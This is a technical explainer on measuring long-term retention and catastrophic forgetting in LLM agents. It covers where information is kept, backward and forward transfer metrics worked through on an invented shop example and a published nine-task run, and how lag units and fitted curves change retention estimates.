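# Measuring long-term retention and catastrophic forgetting in LLM agents

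## What an agent can retain and where it is kept

Long-term retention is the ability of an agent built on a large language model (LLM) to use something it saw or learned long before, after doing much other work. Researchers measure it by giving the agent a piece of information or teaching it a skill, having it do other work, and then using a test, called a probe, to check whether it can still use that information or skill. The lag is the distance between learning and the probe, counted in sessions, tokens, tasks or hours. Retention is the score at a given lag compared with the score just after learning.

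A shop might use such an agent for customer service. In session 2, a customer reports a broken lamp, and the agent agrees to refund 60 euros. In session 40, the customer asks how much the shop still owes. By then, the amount could be in the text given to the model, in notes stored outside the model, in the model's weights, or in none of these.

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software, called the harness, runs it in a loop, feeds it text and carries out the actions it requests, such as looking up an order. The harness also stores any notes the agent keeps. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use "agent" for the model and its prompting and treat the harness as separate. Letting "agent" cover both is more convenient for measurement, because a retention test nearly always tests them together. A session is one continuous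 stretch of interaction, after which the harness normally clears the model's input text. Chen and colleagues point out that one session can contain several tasks and one task can run over several sessions, so a lag of 38 sessions may represent very different amounts of work.

### Three places for one refund

The context window holds the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can read while it generates text. During session 2, the window contains the refund in the customer's own words. By session 40 the refund is normally gone, because each session starts with a fresh window. A developer could include the whole history each time, but it grows with every session, and models use long texts less reliably than short ones. The common remedy is compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which Claude, the company's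 model, writes a summary that replaces the older turns. If that summary is "customer reported a broken lamp, resolved", the window no longer contains the 60 euros, even though the conversation was never interrupted.

External memory is information kept outside both the window and the weights, such as in a folder of text files, a database, or a library of skills written as code. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a directory where it can create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions. In one of Anthropic's examples, which is close to the shop's case, a user asks for help with a customer service ticket. Claude first requests a listing of its memory directory, which the application returns as text. Retrieval is bringing stored material back into the window in this way.

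When the harness retrieves a refund record, the record is in both the database and the prompt. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Memory in Large Language Models* that there is no consensus on whether retrieved documents count as external or contextual memory. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) classifies information by where it persists, so a database record remains external memory even while a copy is in the prompt. This rule is better for a retention test because only the database record outlasts the session. The same paper also counts the model's internal activations, which some experimental systems save and reuse, as a place where information can be kept.

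Agents still need external memory, even with very long context windows. As the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes, a larger window does not carry information from one session to the next. It also offers no way to delete a record or control who sees it. Chen and colleagues describe context length as a property of the model and long-term memory as a property of the system.

That leaves the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. They would contain the refund only if someone had trained the model further on the records of session 2, which is unusual. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), most LLM agents run on frozen models, whose weights stay fixed after the original training, because of the cost and complexity of repeated training. The weights also hold much else from that original training, quite possibly including how shops usually handle broken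 lamps, so a model can make a good guess about a refund it has no record of.

### What changes when an agent learns

A single formula covers all three places. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of professional tasks done in sequence, writes it as

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the stored state that the harness keeps outside the weights, e for the new experience, and U for whatever procedure turns the old θ and s into the new ones; n counts the updates. Without the counters it is (θ, s) → U(θ, s, e). Training the network changes θ. Writing a note changes s. With a frozen model the rule shrinks to

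U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′)

and everything the agent gains from experience has to be in s′. In the shop, e is the record of session 2, U is the harness's way of taking notes (often the model itself decides what to write down), and s′ is the memory folder with one new line about 60 euros and a lamp.

If the harness updates the folder once per session, that line goes through 37 more updates, after sessions 3 to 39, and any of them may shorten it, merge it with another line or remove it. If each update independently has a 99% chance of keeping the line, the chance that it is still there in session 40 is about 69% (0.99 to the power of 37). Real systems will not fail this evenly, but the calculation shows why a store that passes a test one session after writing can do much worse many sessions later.

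For reading, *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) expresses the model's output as a draw from P(X | θ, C), where C is the content of the context window. The stored state s is not in the expression, so a stored refund can influence the answer only if the harness copies it into C. An agent may therefore have a perfect record of the refund and still answer incorrectly.

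Xu and colleagues go further, arguing that because θ is the same in every session, an agent with a growing store has not internalized anything. It resembles a person who writes lessons in a diary and has to look them up each time. Their argument is stronger for skills than for facts. They prove that if a frozen model cannot reliably work out from examples how concepts combine, the number of examples its store needs grows with the square of the number of concepts, whereas a suitable training method may need far fewer. A refund of 60 euros does not raise this difficulty because it is one fact about one customer. It may also change, and the shop may have to delete it. Xu and colleagues themselves often prefer an external store for this kind of information.

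Whichever side is right about the word "learning", removing the store provides a practical check. Without it, a frozen agent should perform as it did on its first day, apart from chance. This holds only if the model stays the same. If the supplier replaced it with a newer one between session 2 and session 40, θ has changed even though nobody trained on the shop's records.

### Testing after a delay and testing after new training

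Measuring retention in agents draws on two older lines of research, one of them from psychology. For *Memory*, Ebbinghaus (1885) learned series of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them without error, waited between about 20 minutes and 31 days, and then learned them again. He measured how much work he saved the second time. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) gives the example of a list that takes 25 repetitions at first and 20 a day later, which is a saving of 5 out of 25, or 20%. Ebbinghaus saved about half the original work after an hour, about a third after a day, and about a fifth after a month. He was his own only subject, but Murre and Dros got a similar curve from one other person, who spent 70 hours on the lists.

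Researchers can use the design of this experiment to test agents, but the shape of the curve does not carry over, because a text file does not fade in 31 days. Time itself affects an agent's store only if the harness acts on it, as in MemoryBank, a system that weakens stored records as they age. Otherwise, new records, rewritten summaries and further training during the interval cause the damage.

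The other line of research, continual learning, starts from that and studies how well a neural network still does an old task after training on a new one. Its best-known result dates from 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the experiment. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 addition facts that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it had learned them thoroughly. Then they trained it on the 17 facts that involve a two, and kept testing it on the ones. Within one to five rounds of the new training, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later they had fallen to 1%, and by round 15 to zero.

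Some loss was expected, because training on the twos adjusts the same weights that produced the answers to the ones. But researchers had hoped that the many small adjustments would largely cancel out, and people who learn two competing lists of word pairs lose the older list only gradually. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that McCloskey and Cohen called the network's loss "catastrophic" because it was so much worse than in humans. Van de Ven and colleagues also note that the same network can learn two tasks if their examples alternate during training, so the loss usually comes from the order of training and not from the network being too small.

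French reports an early connection between the two traditions. Hetherington and Seidenberg applied Ebbinghaus's saving measure to networks and found that some that seemed to have completely lost their old associations could relearn them very quickly. Later work showed that not all catastrophic forgetting is this shallow. LLM researchers have raised the same doubt, using the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance when the knowledge is still stored and can be recovered.

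### Four things called forgetting

Researchers working on agents now use "forgetting" for at least four different events, any of which could affect the shop's refund.

McCloskey and Cohen saw overwriting in the weights, and it still happens. *PEAM* (2026) trained an agent for the game Minecraft on crafting, then gathering, then combat. With full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, performance on the early crafting skills fell by 78.5%. With a separate small set of added weights for each category of skill, the agent showed no measurable loss. Full fine-tuning can also weaken general abilities. In *WeAct* (2026), it lowered a model's scores by 11.6 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by 15.2 points on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The refund could be overwritten in this way only if someone has trained it into the weights.

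An agent can lose stored information without any training. The harness may delete the refund record outright, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that summarizing, merging duplicates and settling conflicts can also destroy useful records without explicit deletion. Stored skills can be lost too. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) let an agent build a skill library of limited size. As its tasks moved from geometry to number theory, new skills displaced useful geometry skills. Compaction can similarly remove useful information from the context window.

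An agent can also fail to find or use a record that is still intact. As a store fills up, the refund line may rank so low in the search results that the harness no longer retrieves it, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls "functional forgetting". *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes the same decay over long sequences of tasks, as stale and low-quality entries come to dominate the retrieved results. Even when the harness retrieves the right record, the model may overlook it or apply it to the wrong order.

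Deliberately dropping stale facts differs from the other cases because here forgetting is the right behavior. Suppose the customer accepts a voucher in place of half the refund in session 20. The shop now owes 30 euros, and an agent that still answers "60" in session 40 has failed to drop the old amount. van de Ven and colleagues remark that deep learning researchers seldom acknowledge how useful forgetting can be when resources are limited. Agents are not yet good at forgetting, at least when a user asks them to. In tests reported in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), a request to forget changed nothing in the store for most memory systems, while one system, LangMem, also deleted facts that nobody had asked it to remove, such as the user's street address. *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that developers who build in forgetting mostly lower a record's weight in the search rather than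 erase it, and that a deleted fact can remain in a summary written earlier.

The term "catastrophic forgetting" originally covered only overwriting in a model's weights, so an agent whose weights are frozen cannot suffer it, even if it loses information kept elsewhere. Usage has since widened. Yu and colleagues group losses through changed workflows, skills, stored memories and weights as "capability erosion", because in each case an update made for new tasks damages something the old tasks relied on. The grouping has some merit, since scores on old tasks may fall in the same way. But Yu and colleagues' mathematical account assumes a loss that varies smoothly with small changes in the agent's state, which suits weights but is at best an analogy for a folder of text files. The remedies also differ. A deleted file is easy to restore if a copy exists, while restoring an overwritten weight means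 going back to an earlier version of the model or training again. It seems better to keep the old term for weights and to give the other losses their own names.

### How much, and from where

Measuring retention therefore requires finding out both how much the agent has retained, by comparing its score at a given lag with its score just after learning, and what made the answer possible. Suppose the agent correctly replies "60 euros" in session 40, and nothing has changed since session 2. The figure may have come from the memory folder, or from the old message if it was still in the context window. The agent may also have looked up the price of the lamp and assumed a full refund, or the customer may have opened with "Where are my 60 euros?" The score is the same in each case. A wrong answer also has several possible causes. The agent may never have written the sum down, a later update may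 have removed it, or the harness may not have looked where it was stored in the folder.

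## Computing forgetting from scores on a sequence of tasks

It is easier to find out how much an agent has retained than where the information came from, and continual learning researchers have a standard procedure for it. They give the learner several tasks in sequence, test it after each one, and enter the scores in a table. A task here means a kind of work with its own set of test questions, such as handling refunds, and not one customer's request. Suppose the shop's agent first learns to handle refunds, then deliveries, then warranties. Its table might look like this, with invented scores in percent:

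| | Refunds | Deliveries | Warranties |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning refunds | 80 | 35 | 22 |
| After learning deliveries | 84 | 70 | 31 |
| After learning warranties | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| Before learning anything | 30 | 30 | 20 |

The first three rows form the score table R, where R(i,j) is the score on task j after the agent has learned task i. For example, R(2,1) is 84, the refunds score after the agent has learned deliveries. The diagonal (80, 70, 75) contains each task's score just after the agent learned it. Entries below the diagonal are later scores on old tasks, and entries above it are scores on tasks the agent has yet to learn.

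Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined three averages over this table. For T tasks, with b(j) as the score on task j before any learning, they are:

ACC = the mean of R(T,j) over all T tasks

BWT = the mean of R(T,j) − R(j,j) over tasks 1 to T−1

FWT = the mean of R(j−1,j) − b(j) over tasks 2 to T

Final average accuracy (ACC) is the mean of the last row, which is 71 for the shop. Backward transfer (BWT) is the average change from the diagonal to the last row for all tasks but the last, and a negative value means forgetting. The refunds score fell by 8 points and the deliveries score by 4, so BWT is −6. Forward transfer (FWT) is the average change in a task's score between the start, when the agent has learned nothing, and just before it learns that task, for all tasks but the first. The deliveries score rose by 5 points and the warranties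 score by 11, so FWT is 8.

### What the averages hide

A final average of 71% could come from an agent that learned every task to 71% and forgot nothing, or from one that reached 90% and then forgot much of what it learned. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato report a similar pair of results on 20 versions of a handwritten-digit recognition task, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. Twenty small separate networks, one per task, reached an average accuracy of 0.56 with no forgetting, since training one network cannot affect the others. A single network trained with elastic weight consolidation, a method that discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, reached 0.55 with a BWT of −0.19.

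ACC and BWT together show how much each network had learned. The average score just after learning is ACC − BWT × (T−1)/T, where the factor (T−1)/T accounts for the last task, which has had no time to be forgotten. This average is about 0.73 for the single network and 0.56 for the small ones. *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs* (2024) reports it directly, as "learning accuracy", next to forgetting.

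A different weakness of BWT is that gains on some old tasks cancel losses on others. *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues, 2018) splits BWT into a "remembering" score for negative values and a separate score for improvement. But it makes the split after averaging, so a 10-point gain on refunds would still hide a 10-point loss on deliveries. It is safer to look at each task separately.

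BWT also ignores everything between the first score and the last. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, therefore measure forgetting from the best earlier score:

F = the mean of [best earlier score on task j − R(T,j)] over tasks 1 to T−1

In their example, a task has successive scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Its forgetting is 0.3, the drop from its peak to its final score, whereas BWT gives a loss of only 0.2 because it doesn't count the rise to 0.8. In the shop, refunds peaked at 84, so F is (12 + 4)/2 = 8 instead of 6.

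This definition is reasonable for finding out what the agent could once do and no longer can, but less suitable for deciding whether the later learning did harm. An agent that goes from 0.7 to 0.8 and back to 0.7 has forgotten 0.1 by this measure, although it ended where it began. The highest of several scores is also partly luck, which pushes F upward, and this effect grows with the number of tests.

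FWT comes from the same table, although it doesn't measure retention. It uses only the agent's score on a task just before learning it, so it misses any effect on how fast the agent learns. If experience with refunds lets the agent learn deliveries in half the time, but doesn't help it handle any deliveries before it starts learning them, FWT is zero.

Chaudhry and colleagues also measure failure to learn, which they call intransigence. It is the score of a reference model trained on all the data at once, minus R(j,j). They introduced it because heavily protecting old tasks makes a network worse at new ones. A method can therefore score well on forgetting just because it learned very little.

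### A real run over nine tasks

*LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for an agent that runs on GPT-4o-mini, an older small model from OpenAI, with frozen weights. The agent's memory system, Synapse, stores records of completed tasks and retrieves similar ones as examples for the model. Qiu and colleagues loaded records from ten environments into the memory, one environment after another, and tested the agent on nine of them. The table below lists the results in percent, in the order the environments were learned, with drops calculated from the published scores.

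| Task | Just after learning | Best earlier score | Final score | Drop from first score (points) | Drop from best score (points) | Drop from first score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld (household chores) | 48.51 | 50.75 | 44.78 | 3.73 | 5.97 | 7.69 |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 35.25 | 38.13 | 35.25 | 0.00 | 2.88 | 0.00 |
| APIBank (software tools) | 45.42 | 45.42 | 36.64 | 8.78 | 8.78 | 19.33 |
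| τ-bench (retail service) | 26.09 | 26.09 | 25.22 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia questions) | 36.00 | 36.00 | 31.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 13.89 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 34.00 | 34.00 | 32.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 5.88 |
| ToolQA (database questions) | 71.25 | 71.25 | 68.75 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 3.51 |
| MiniWoB++ (simple web pages) | 77.08 | 77.08 | 75.00 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.70 |
| Mind2Web (real websites) | 3.97 | – | 3.97 | – | – | – |
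| Mean | 41.95 | – | 39.18 | 3.12 | 3.76 | 7.04 |

The final average accuracy is 39.18%, backward transfer (BWT) is −3.12 points, and best-minus-final forgetting is 3.76 points. The run's scores are not enough to compute forward transfer, because Qiu and colleagues tested the agent only on tasks it had already learned.

The gap between 3.12 and 3.76 comes entirely from AlfWorld and ScienceWorld, where the agent did better at some later point than just after learning. ScienceWorld goes from no forgetting to the fourth most forgotten task because of a single peak of 38.13% after τ-bench, or 53 correct test tasks out of 139 instead of 49. True best-minus-final forgetting may be higher than 3.76, since 13 of the 45 cells on and below the diagonal are blank and could hide more peaks. BWT is unaffected because it uses only the diagonal and the last row, which are complete.

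Both measures depend on where the sequence ends. AlfWorld's successive scores were 48.51, 50.75, 41.79, 40.30, 45.52 and 44.78, with the fourth measured after WebShop. If Qiu and colleagues had stopped there, AlfWorld would have been the most forgotten task, down 8.21 points compared with 5.73 for APIBank. By the end of the full sequence, AlfWorld had recovered more than half of its loss, while APIBank had fallen further.

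Qiu and colleagues report backward transfer as a percentage of the score just after learning, which averages −7.04% here. The three most forgotten tasks are still APIBank, HotpotQA and AlfWorld, in that order. WebShop moves from sixth place to fourth, because a 2-point loss is a larger percentage when the starting score is only 34, and MiniWoB++ drops from fifth to seventh. Such small differences deserve little weight, because the agent's losses on τ-bench and MiniWoB++ each amount to one test task.

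Another possible divisor is the stand-alone score of an agent that has learned only the task in question. Qiu and colleagues describe this score and give 35.97% for ScienceWorld, close to the 35.25% that the agent reached when learning tasks in sequence. However, their published percentages match the results of dividing by the score just after learning.

Most of the loss that puts APIBank first cannot be forgetting in the ordinary sense, because the agent had almost nothing to forget. GPT-4o-mini scored 44.27% on APIBank with no memory, and loading the APIBank records raised this by only about one point, to 45.42%. The score then fell to 36.64%, well below the score without memory. The later records seem to have interfered, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that Synapse retrieves irrelevant records as its store fills up. HotpotQA shows the same pattern, with 38% without memory, 36% just after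 learning and 31% at the end.

On MiniWoB++, by contrast, memory had raised the score from 27.08% to 77.08%, and the agent lost only 2 of those 50 points. The comparison is rough because Synapse also changes how the agent presents its current situation to the model. Still, the score without memory shows whether the agent lost something it had learned on a task or had never learned much.

### Points, percentages and agents that learned nothing

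Whether to measure the loss in points or as a percentage can matter more when comparing agents than when comparing tasks. Qiu and colleagues also tested AutoSkill, a memory system that extracts skills from successful attempts, with three different models. With two of them, the agent's AlfWorld score fell as it went on to other tasks. The final scores and percentages that Qiu and colleagues published are enough to work out the first scores:

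| AutoSkill on AlfWorld | No memory | Just after learning | Final | Drop in points | Drop in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4o-mini | 10.45 | 20.15 | 6.72 | 13.43 | 67 |
| With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 47.01 | 61.94 | 43.28 | 18.66 | 30 |

The DeepSeek agent lost more points, but the GPT-4o-mini agent forgot more than twice as much in percentage terms. Comparing points is unfair to the DeepSeek agent because the GPT-4o-mini agent, with a score of 20.15, could not have lost 18.66 points without failing almost every task. But the percentages are not clearly right either. Each agent ended exactly 3.73 points, or five of the 134 test tasks, below the same model without memory, so the two results are equally bad for someone deciding whether to switch AutoSkill on.

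*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses the ratio in its simplest form, 1 − R(T,j)/R(j,j), so that 0 means no forgetting and 1 means complete forgetting. When the first score is low, a small drop in score counts as a lot of forgetting. On Mind2Web, the agent with Synapse solved about 10 of 252 test tasks just after learning. If Mind2Web had come earlier in the sequence, losing two of those ten would have counted as 20% forgetting, although the score would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points. If the first score is zero, the ratio is undefined.

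Averaging makes this worse, because one task with a large percentage change can outweigh all the others. In Qiu and colleagues' results with GPT-4o-mini, ExpeL, a memory system that draws general lessons from past attempts, has an average backward transfer of +3.10%. Nearly all of this apparent improvement on old tasks after learning new ones comes from ScienceWorld, where the score rose by 24.37%, or about 7 points. The other seven tasks average close to zero, and the scores on AlfWorld and APIBank fell by 6 to 7%.

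*An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) instead divides by the original model's score before any fine-tuning. This suits abilities like general knowledge, which the model had before the sequence began and which therefore have no "just after learning" score. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues mention earlier measures that compare the learner with a network trained on all the data at once, or with one whose weights are random. Comparing with the fully trained network shows how much performance is lost by learning in sequence, including on tasks the learner never learned properly. A network with random weights scores roughly what guessing would, which is a useful baseline for multiple-choice tests, where a score of 25% may reflect no knowledge.

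No choice of divisor corrects for an agent that learned nothing. A frozen agent without memory learns nothing that it could later forget, so its backward transfer and its forgetting are both zero, apart from chance. By that standard, GPT-4o-mini with no memory (0%) beats GPT-4o-mini with Synapse (−7.04%), even though its final average is more than 10 points lower, at 28.84%. *FoCL* (2020), a study of networks that generate images, states that its forgetting score is meaningful only if the model first learned the task well enough.

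Researchers can remove much of this ambiguity by publishing three numbers for each task: the score without memory, the score just after learning and the final score. Readers can then calculate the drop in points, the percentage drop or the share of the improvement that the agent kept. They can also see when one of these measures makes no sense, as with APIBank, where the agent's score fell by more than seven times as much as it had risen.

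### When the choice of measure changes the winner

*Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton, 2021), which predates LLM agents, showed that changing how forgetting is measured can change which method comes out best. It compared four optimizers, the procedures that use a network's errors to update its weights: plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), SGD with momentum, RMSProp and Adam.

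In one experiment, a small network learned to tell apart two handwritten digits, then two other digits, then the first pair and the second pair again. It moved on whenever its running accuracy had stayed at 90% for five steps. Ashley and colleagues repeated this 500 times for each optimizer and applied four measures. Retention was the accuracy on the first pair after the network had mastered the second. Relearning was how much faster the network mastered the first pair the second time, which is Ebbinghaus's idea of saved work. Activation overlap was how similarly two examples activate the units inside the network, and pairwise interference was how much training on one example changes the error on another.

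RMSProp did best on retention and SGD did best on relearning. On average, SGD needed about 106 steps to master the first pair initially and 52 the second time, a saving of about half. RMSProp needed 60 and then 49, a saving of less than a fifth. RMSProp was faster both times, but it had learned so quickly the first time that it had fewer steps to save. As with points and percentages, the measure of what remains depends on how well the learner did at the start.

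The other measures also ranked the optimizers differently. SGD with momentum tied for first place on activation overlap and for last place on retention. When Ashley and colleagues replaced the digits with pictures of clothing, accuracy on the old pair fell below 0.1% with every optimizer, so they could no longer be ranked by retention, only by relearning.

They recommend using at least retention and relearning together for networks that learn one task after another. Their networks had only one or two hidden layers, so the ranking of optimizers may not hold for LLMs. Their finding about measures is harder to dismiss, because all four had a sensible rationale and a researcher who had picked just one could have reached a different conclusion. For agents with frozen weights, retention still applies directly, while relearning is most useful after someone has retrained the model. Activation overlap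 and pairwise interference describe what happens inside a network as it trains, so adding a line to a memory folder does not affect them.

### Using the table for an agent with frozen weights

The Synapse run shows that the forgetting calculation works even when the agent's weights stay fixed, though other parts of the method need more care. In this case, R(i,j) is the score on task j using the memory store saved after task i.

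Forward transfer needs a different baseline for LLM agents. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato took the baseline score b(j) from a network with random weights, which can do little more than guess. A pretrained LLM can already do many of the tasks, so the sensible baseline is the same model with an empty memory store. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) uses a fresh frozen model as the baseline to test whether experience from one environment helps in another. Memory from each of three other environments improved the agent's success on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software, but reduced it on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends a similar method for measuring learning in general, which compares an agent that keeps its memory with a matched agent whose memory is reset.

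The same study of where agents should adapt leaves out the diagonal of its transfer table, because those cells would test the agent on tasks it had already worked on. Reusing tasks matters more for a memory store than for a trained network, because the store can contain a test task's complete solution for the agent to copy. The score just after learning would then be very high, and any later drop might mean only that the agent had failed to find that record. Qiu and colleagues avoided this by keeping their 1,230 test tasks separate from the roughly 12,500 records used for learning.

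They also had a clear learning phase, since they loaded one environment's records before moving on to the next. A deployed agent usually has no such phase. In the shop, refunds, deliveries and warranties arrive mixed together and the agent learns while it works, so there is no moment when it has "learned refunds" and therefore no R(j,j). *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025) notes that forgetting and forward transfer are also not well defined for robots when the boundaries between tasks are blurry.

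Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's table offers a partial solution because it can have more rows than tasks. The shop could test its agent on all three kinds of work after every ten sessions and record each round of tests as a row. It would still have to choose which row counts as the starting point, preferably before seeing the scores, so that it couldn't pick a convenient peak or dip.

Forgetting can be hard to compute from a score table even when the tasks have clear boundaries. In *Continual Learning Exam*, each task is a ladder of five assignments, and an agent may update its memory several times during one assignment. A table with one row per assignment would therefore differ from a table with one row per update. Agents also have to pass each assignment to unlock the next, and even the best system finished all five in only 23.3% of the ladders. Most score tables from these runs would therefore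 end early, and the weakest agents would have the shortest tables and the fewest earlier assignments to forget.

Testing can also change what an agent remembers. A researcher can test an ordinary network without changing its weights, but an agent's harness may save a test like any other session. Suppose a researcher asks the shop's agent in session 20 how much the shop owes the customer with the broken lamp, and the agent correctly answers 60 euros. If the harness writes that answer down, a correct reply in session 40 may rely on that note, in which case the true lag is 20 sessions instead of 38. Repeated testing could therefore make retention look better than it is, or worse if the extra notes clutter the memory store.

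The remedy is to let the agent read its memory during a test but not write to it. *Learning on the Job* (2026) uses read-only stores when it gives one model's memories to another, and compares each model with its own score without memory. A full table also takes many test runs. For a single agent in Qiu and colleagues' set-up, filling every cell on and below the diagonal would take 6,330 runs, compared with 2,208 for just the diagonal and the last row. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of runs by following one repeated task through the sequence, and lets only the tasks in between update the memory.

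Memory stores are usually smaller and easier to copy than weights. A researcher can save the store after every task, decide later which cells are worth filling, and run those tests on the copies, as long as the provider still offers the same model.

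## Measuring how recall of a fact changes with its age

In a score table, handling refunds counts as one task. Researchers can also test a single fact, such as the 60 euros owed for the lamp, by asking the same question repeatedly as the fact gets older. Plotting the share of correct answers against the fact's age gives a retention curve. Some benchmarks report retention without such a curve. *StoryBench* (Wan and Ma, 2025) scores "knowledge retention" in an interactive story by overall accuracy, first-try accuracy and the longest run of correct choices. A model that forgets old events could get the same three scores as one that makes occasional random mistakes.

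### Choosing the unit of lag

Lag can be measured in sessions or tokens, but the number of tokens per session varies widely between tests. *Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used chat histories of about a million tokens spread over 109 to 136 sessions, so 20 sessions contain roughly 160,000 tokens. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) used shorter sessions, 20 of which contain about 49,000 tokens. *PACE* (Chatterjee, 2026) tested definitions that were 1.8 million tokens old within a single session, which is a lag of zero sessions.

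The ranking of two agents can depend on whether a fact's age is measured in sessions or tokens. Suppose agent A uses 10,000 tokens per session and agent B uses 2,000. After 20 sessions, A recalls 60% of its facts and B recalls 70%, so B ranks higher. But A's 20 sessions contain 200,000 tokens, and B needs 100 sessions to reach that many. If B recalls only 50% by then, A ranks higher at a lag of 200,000 tokens.

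It is sensible to measure a fact's age in the unit in which forgetting happens. If the harness rewrites its notes once per session, a line can be lost at each rewrite, so sessions are a natural unit. *FadeMem* (2026) describes a memory system that weakens unused records day by day, so clock time is the natural unit there. For facts in the context window, the number of other items may matter more than the amount of text. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) padded short lists to the length of long ones and found that the models' behavior still depended mainly on the number of items. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) likewise found that models locate a fact by its order of mention, not its distance in tokens, so for such models 50 short facts may be a longer lag than 50,000 tokens of idle chat.

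Recall within a session and recall across sessions should be plotted separately, because the end of a session normally clears the context window. In *AstroMemBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate spacecraft, the basic agent scored 62 points higher when a question came in the same session as the information than when it came in a new one. A single curve of recall against age in tokens would make this one large drop look like a gradual decline.

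The harness can log all of these units for every probe, so a researcher can choose one for the main result and still redraw the curve in the others. The researcher also has to define when a fact's age begins. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder--Decoder LLMs* (2026) counts from the oldest conversation turn needed for the answer. If the customer with the broken lamp repeats the amount in session 30, the count restarts from that session.

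Researchers should set the gap between when an agent finds a piece of information and when it uses it, where they can. *TIDE* (2026) instead observed this gap as agents did simulated household tasks. Successful attempts had mostly short gaps, while failed ones included many long gaps. But an agent that is lost for some other reason also takes longer to use what it found, so the long gaps may be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

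### Counting only facts the agent once recalled

An agent cannot forget a fact it never managed to store. Retention at lag d therefore counts only the facts that the agent recalled at once:

retention(d) = facts recalled both at once and at lag d ÷ facts recalled at once

Suppose the shop gives its agent 100 facts. The agent recalls 90 of them immediately, 72 of those 90 after 10 sessions, and 54 of the 90 after 40 sessions. Retention is 72/90 = 80% after 10 sessions and 54/90 = 60% after 40.

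Dividing the later accuracy score by the earlier one gives a slightly different result. If the agent also gets three of the other ten facts right after 10 sessions, its accuracy is 75%, and 75/90 is 83%. An agent can get a fact right only later because a search finds a record it missed before, or because a later session repeated the fact. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026), a study of image classifiers, separately reports the chance of losing an item that is currently correct and the chance of regaining one that is currently wrong. Both measures would also suit agents, whose answers can easily switch between right and wrong.

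Conditional retention, the share of initially recalled facts that an agent still recalls later, can make a weak agent look better than it is. If one agent initially recalls only the 40 easiest facts and another recalls 90, the first agent's retention is measured on easier facts. The fairest comparison uses only the facts that both agents initially recalled and also reports their initial scores. Lucky guesses on the first test can also distort the results, because a wrong guess later looks like forgetting. Asking each question several times at the start reduces this error.

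The review *Measuring forgetting* describes a long dispute among psychologists over how to compare forgetting in people who start at different levels of recall. Slamecka and McElree gave people one or three chances to study a list, found that the extra study barely changed how fast they forgot, and concluded that researchers need not equalize the starting levels. Loftus objected by analogy to radioactive decay, in which a large lump loses more material than a small one in the same time, even if both decay at the same rate. Rivera-Lares, Logie and colleagues (2022), in *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning*, supported Slamecka and McElree's finding in people. There is little reason to assume the same independence in LLM agents, because an agent that stores more may also fill up its search results faster.

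*Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) instead plots how much better the model's answers are than those of the same model with its memory removed. It also replaces every negative value with zero and smooths the curve so that it never rises. Replacing negative values would hide cases like APIBank in Qiu and colleagues' run, where later records pushed the score below the level without memory, and the smoothing would hide recoveries like the one on AlfWorld.

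### Why a half-life depends on the curve

The half-life is the lag at which retention reaches 50%. It is a convenient summary, but unless the researcher tested that lag, the number comes from a fitted curve.

An exponential curve, R(d) = e^(−λd), assumes that the agent loses the same fraction of its remaining facts in every session. Fitting it to the shop's first result gives λ = −ln(0.80)/10 = 0.0223 and a half-life of 31 sessions. It also predicts retention of 0.80⁴ = 41% after 40 sessions, when the agent in fact still recalls 60%. Other common curves give very different answers from the same data:

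| Curve | Fitted to | Retention at 40 sessions | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, e^(−λd) | 10 sessions | 41% | 31 sessions |
| Power law, (1 + d)^(−a) | 10 sessions | 71% | about 1,700 sessions |
| Power law with a time scale, (1 + μd)^(−a) | 10 and 40 sessions | 60% | about 80 sessions |
| Exponential with a floor, c + (1 − c)e^(−λd) | 10 and 40 sessions | 60% | never (floor at 56%) |

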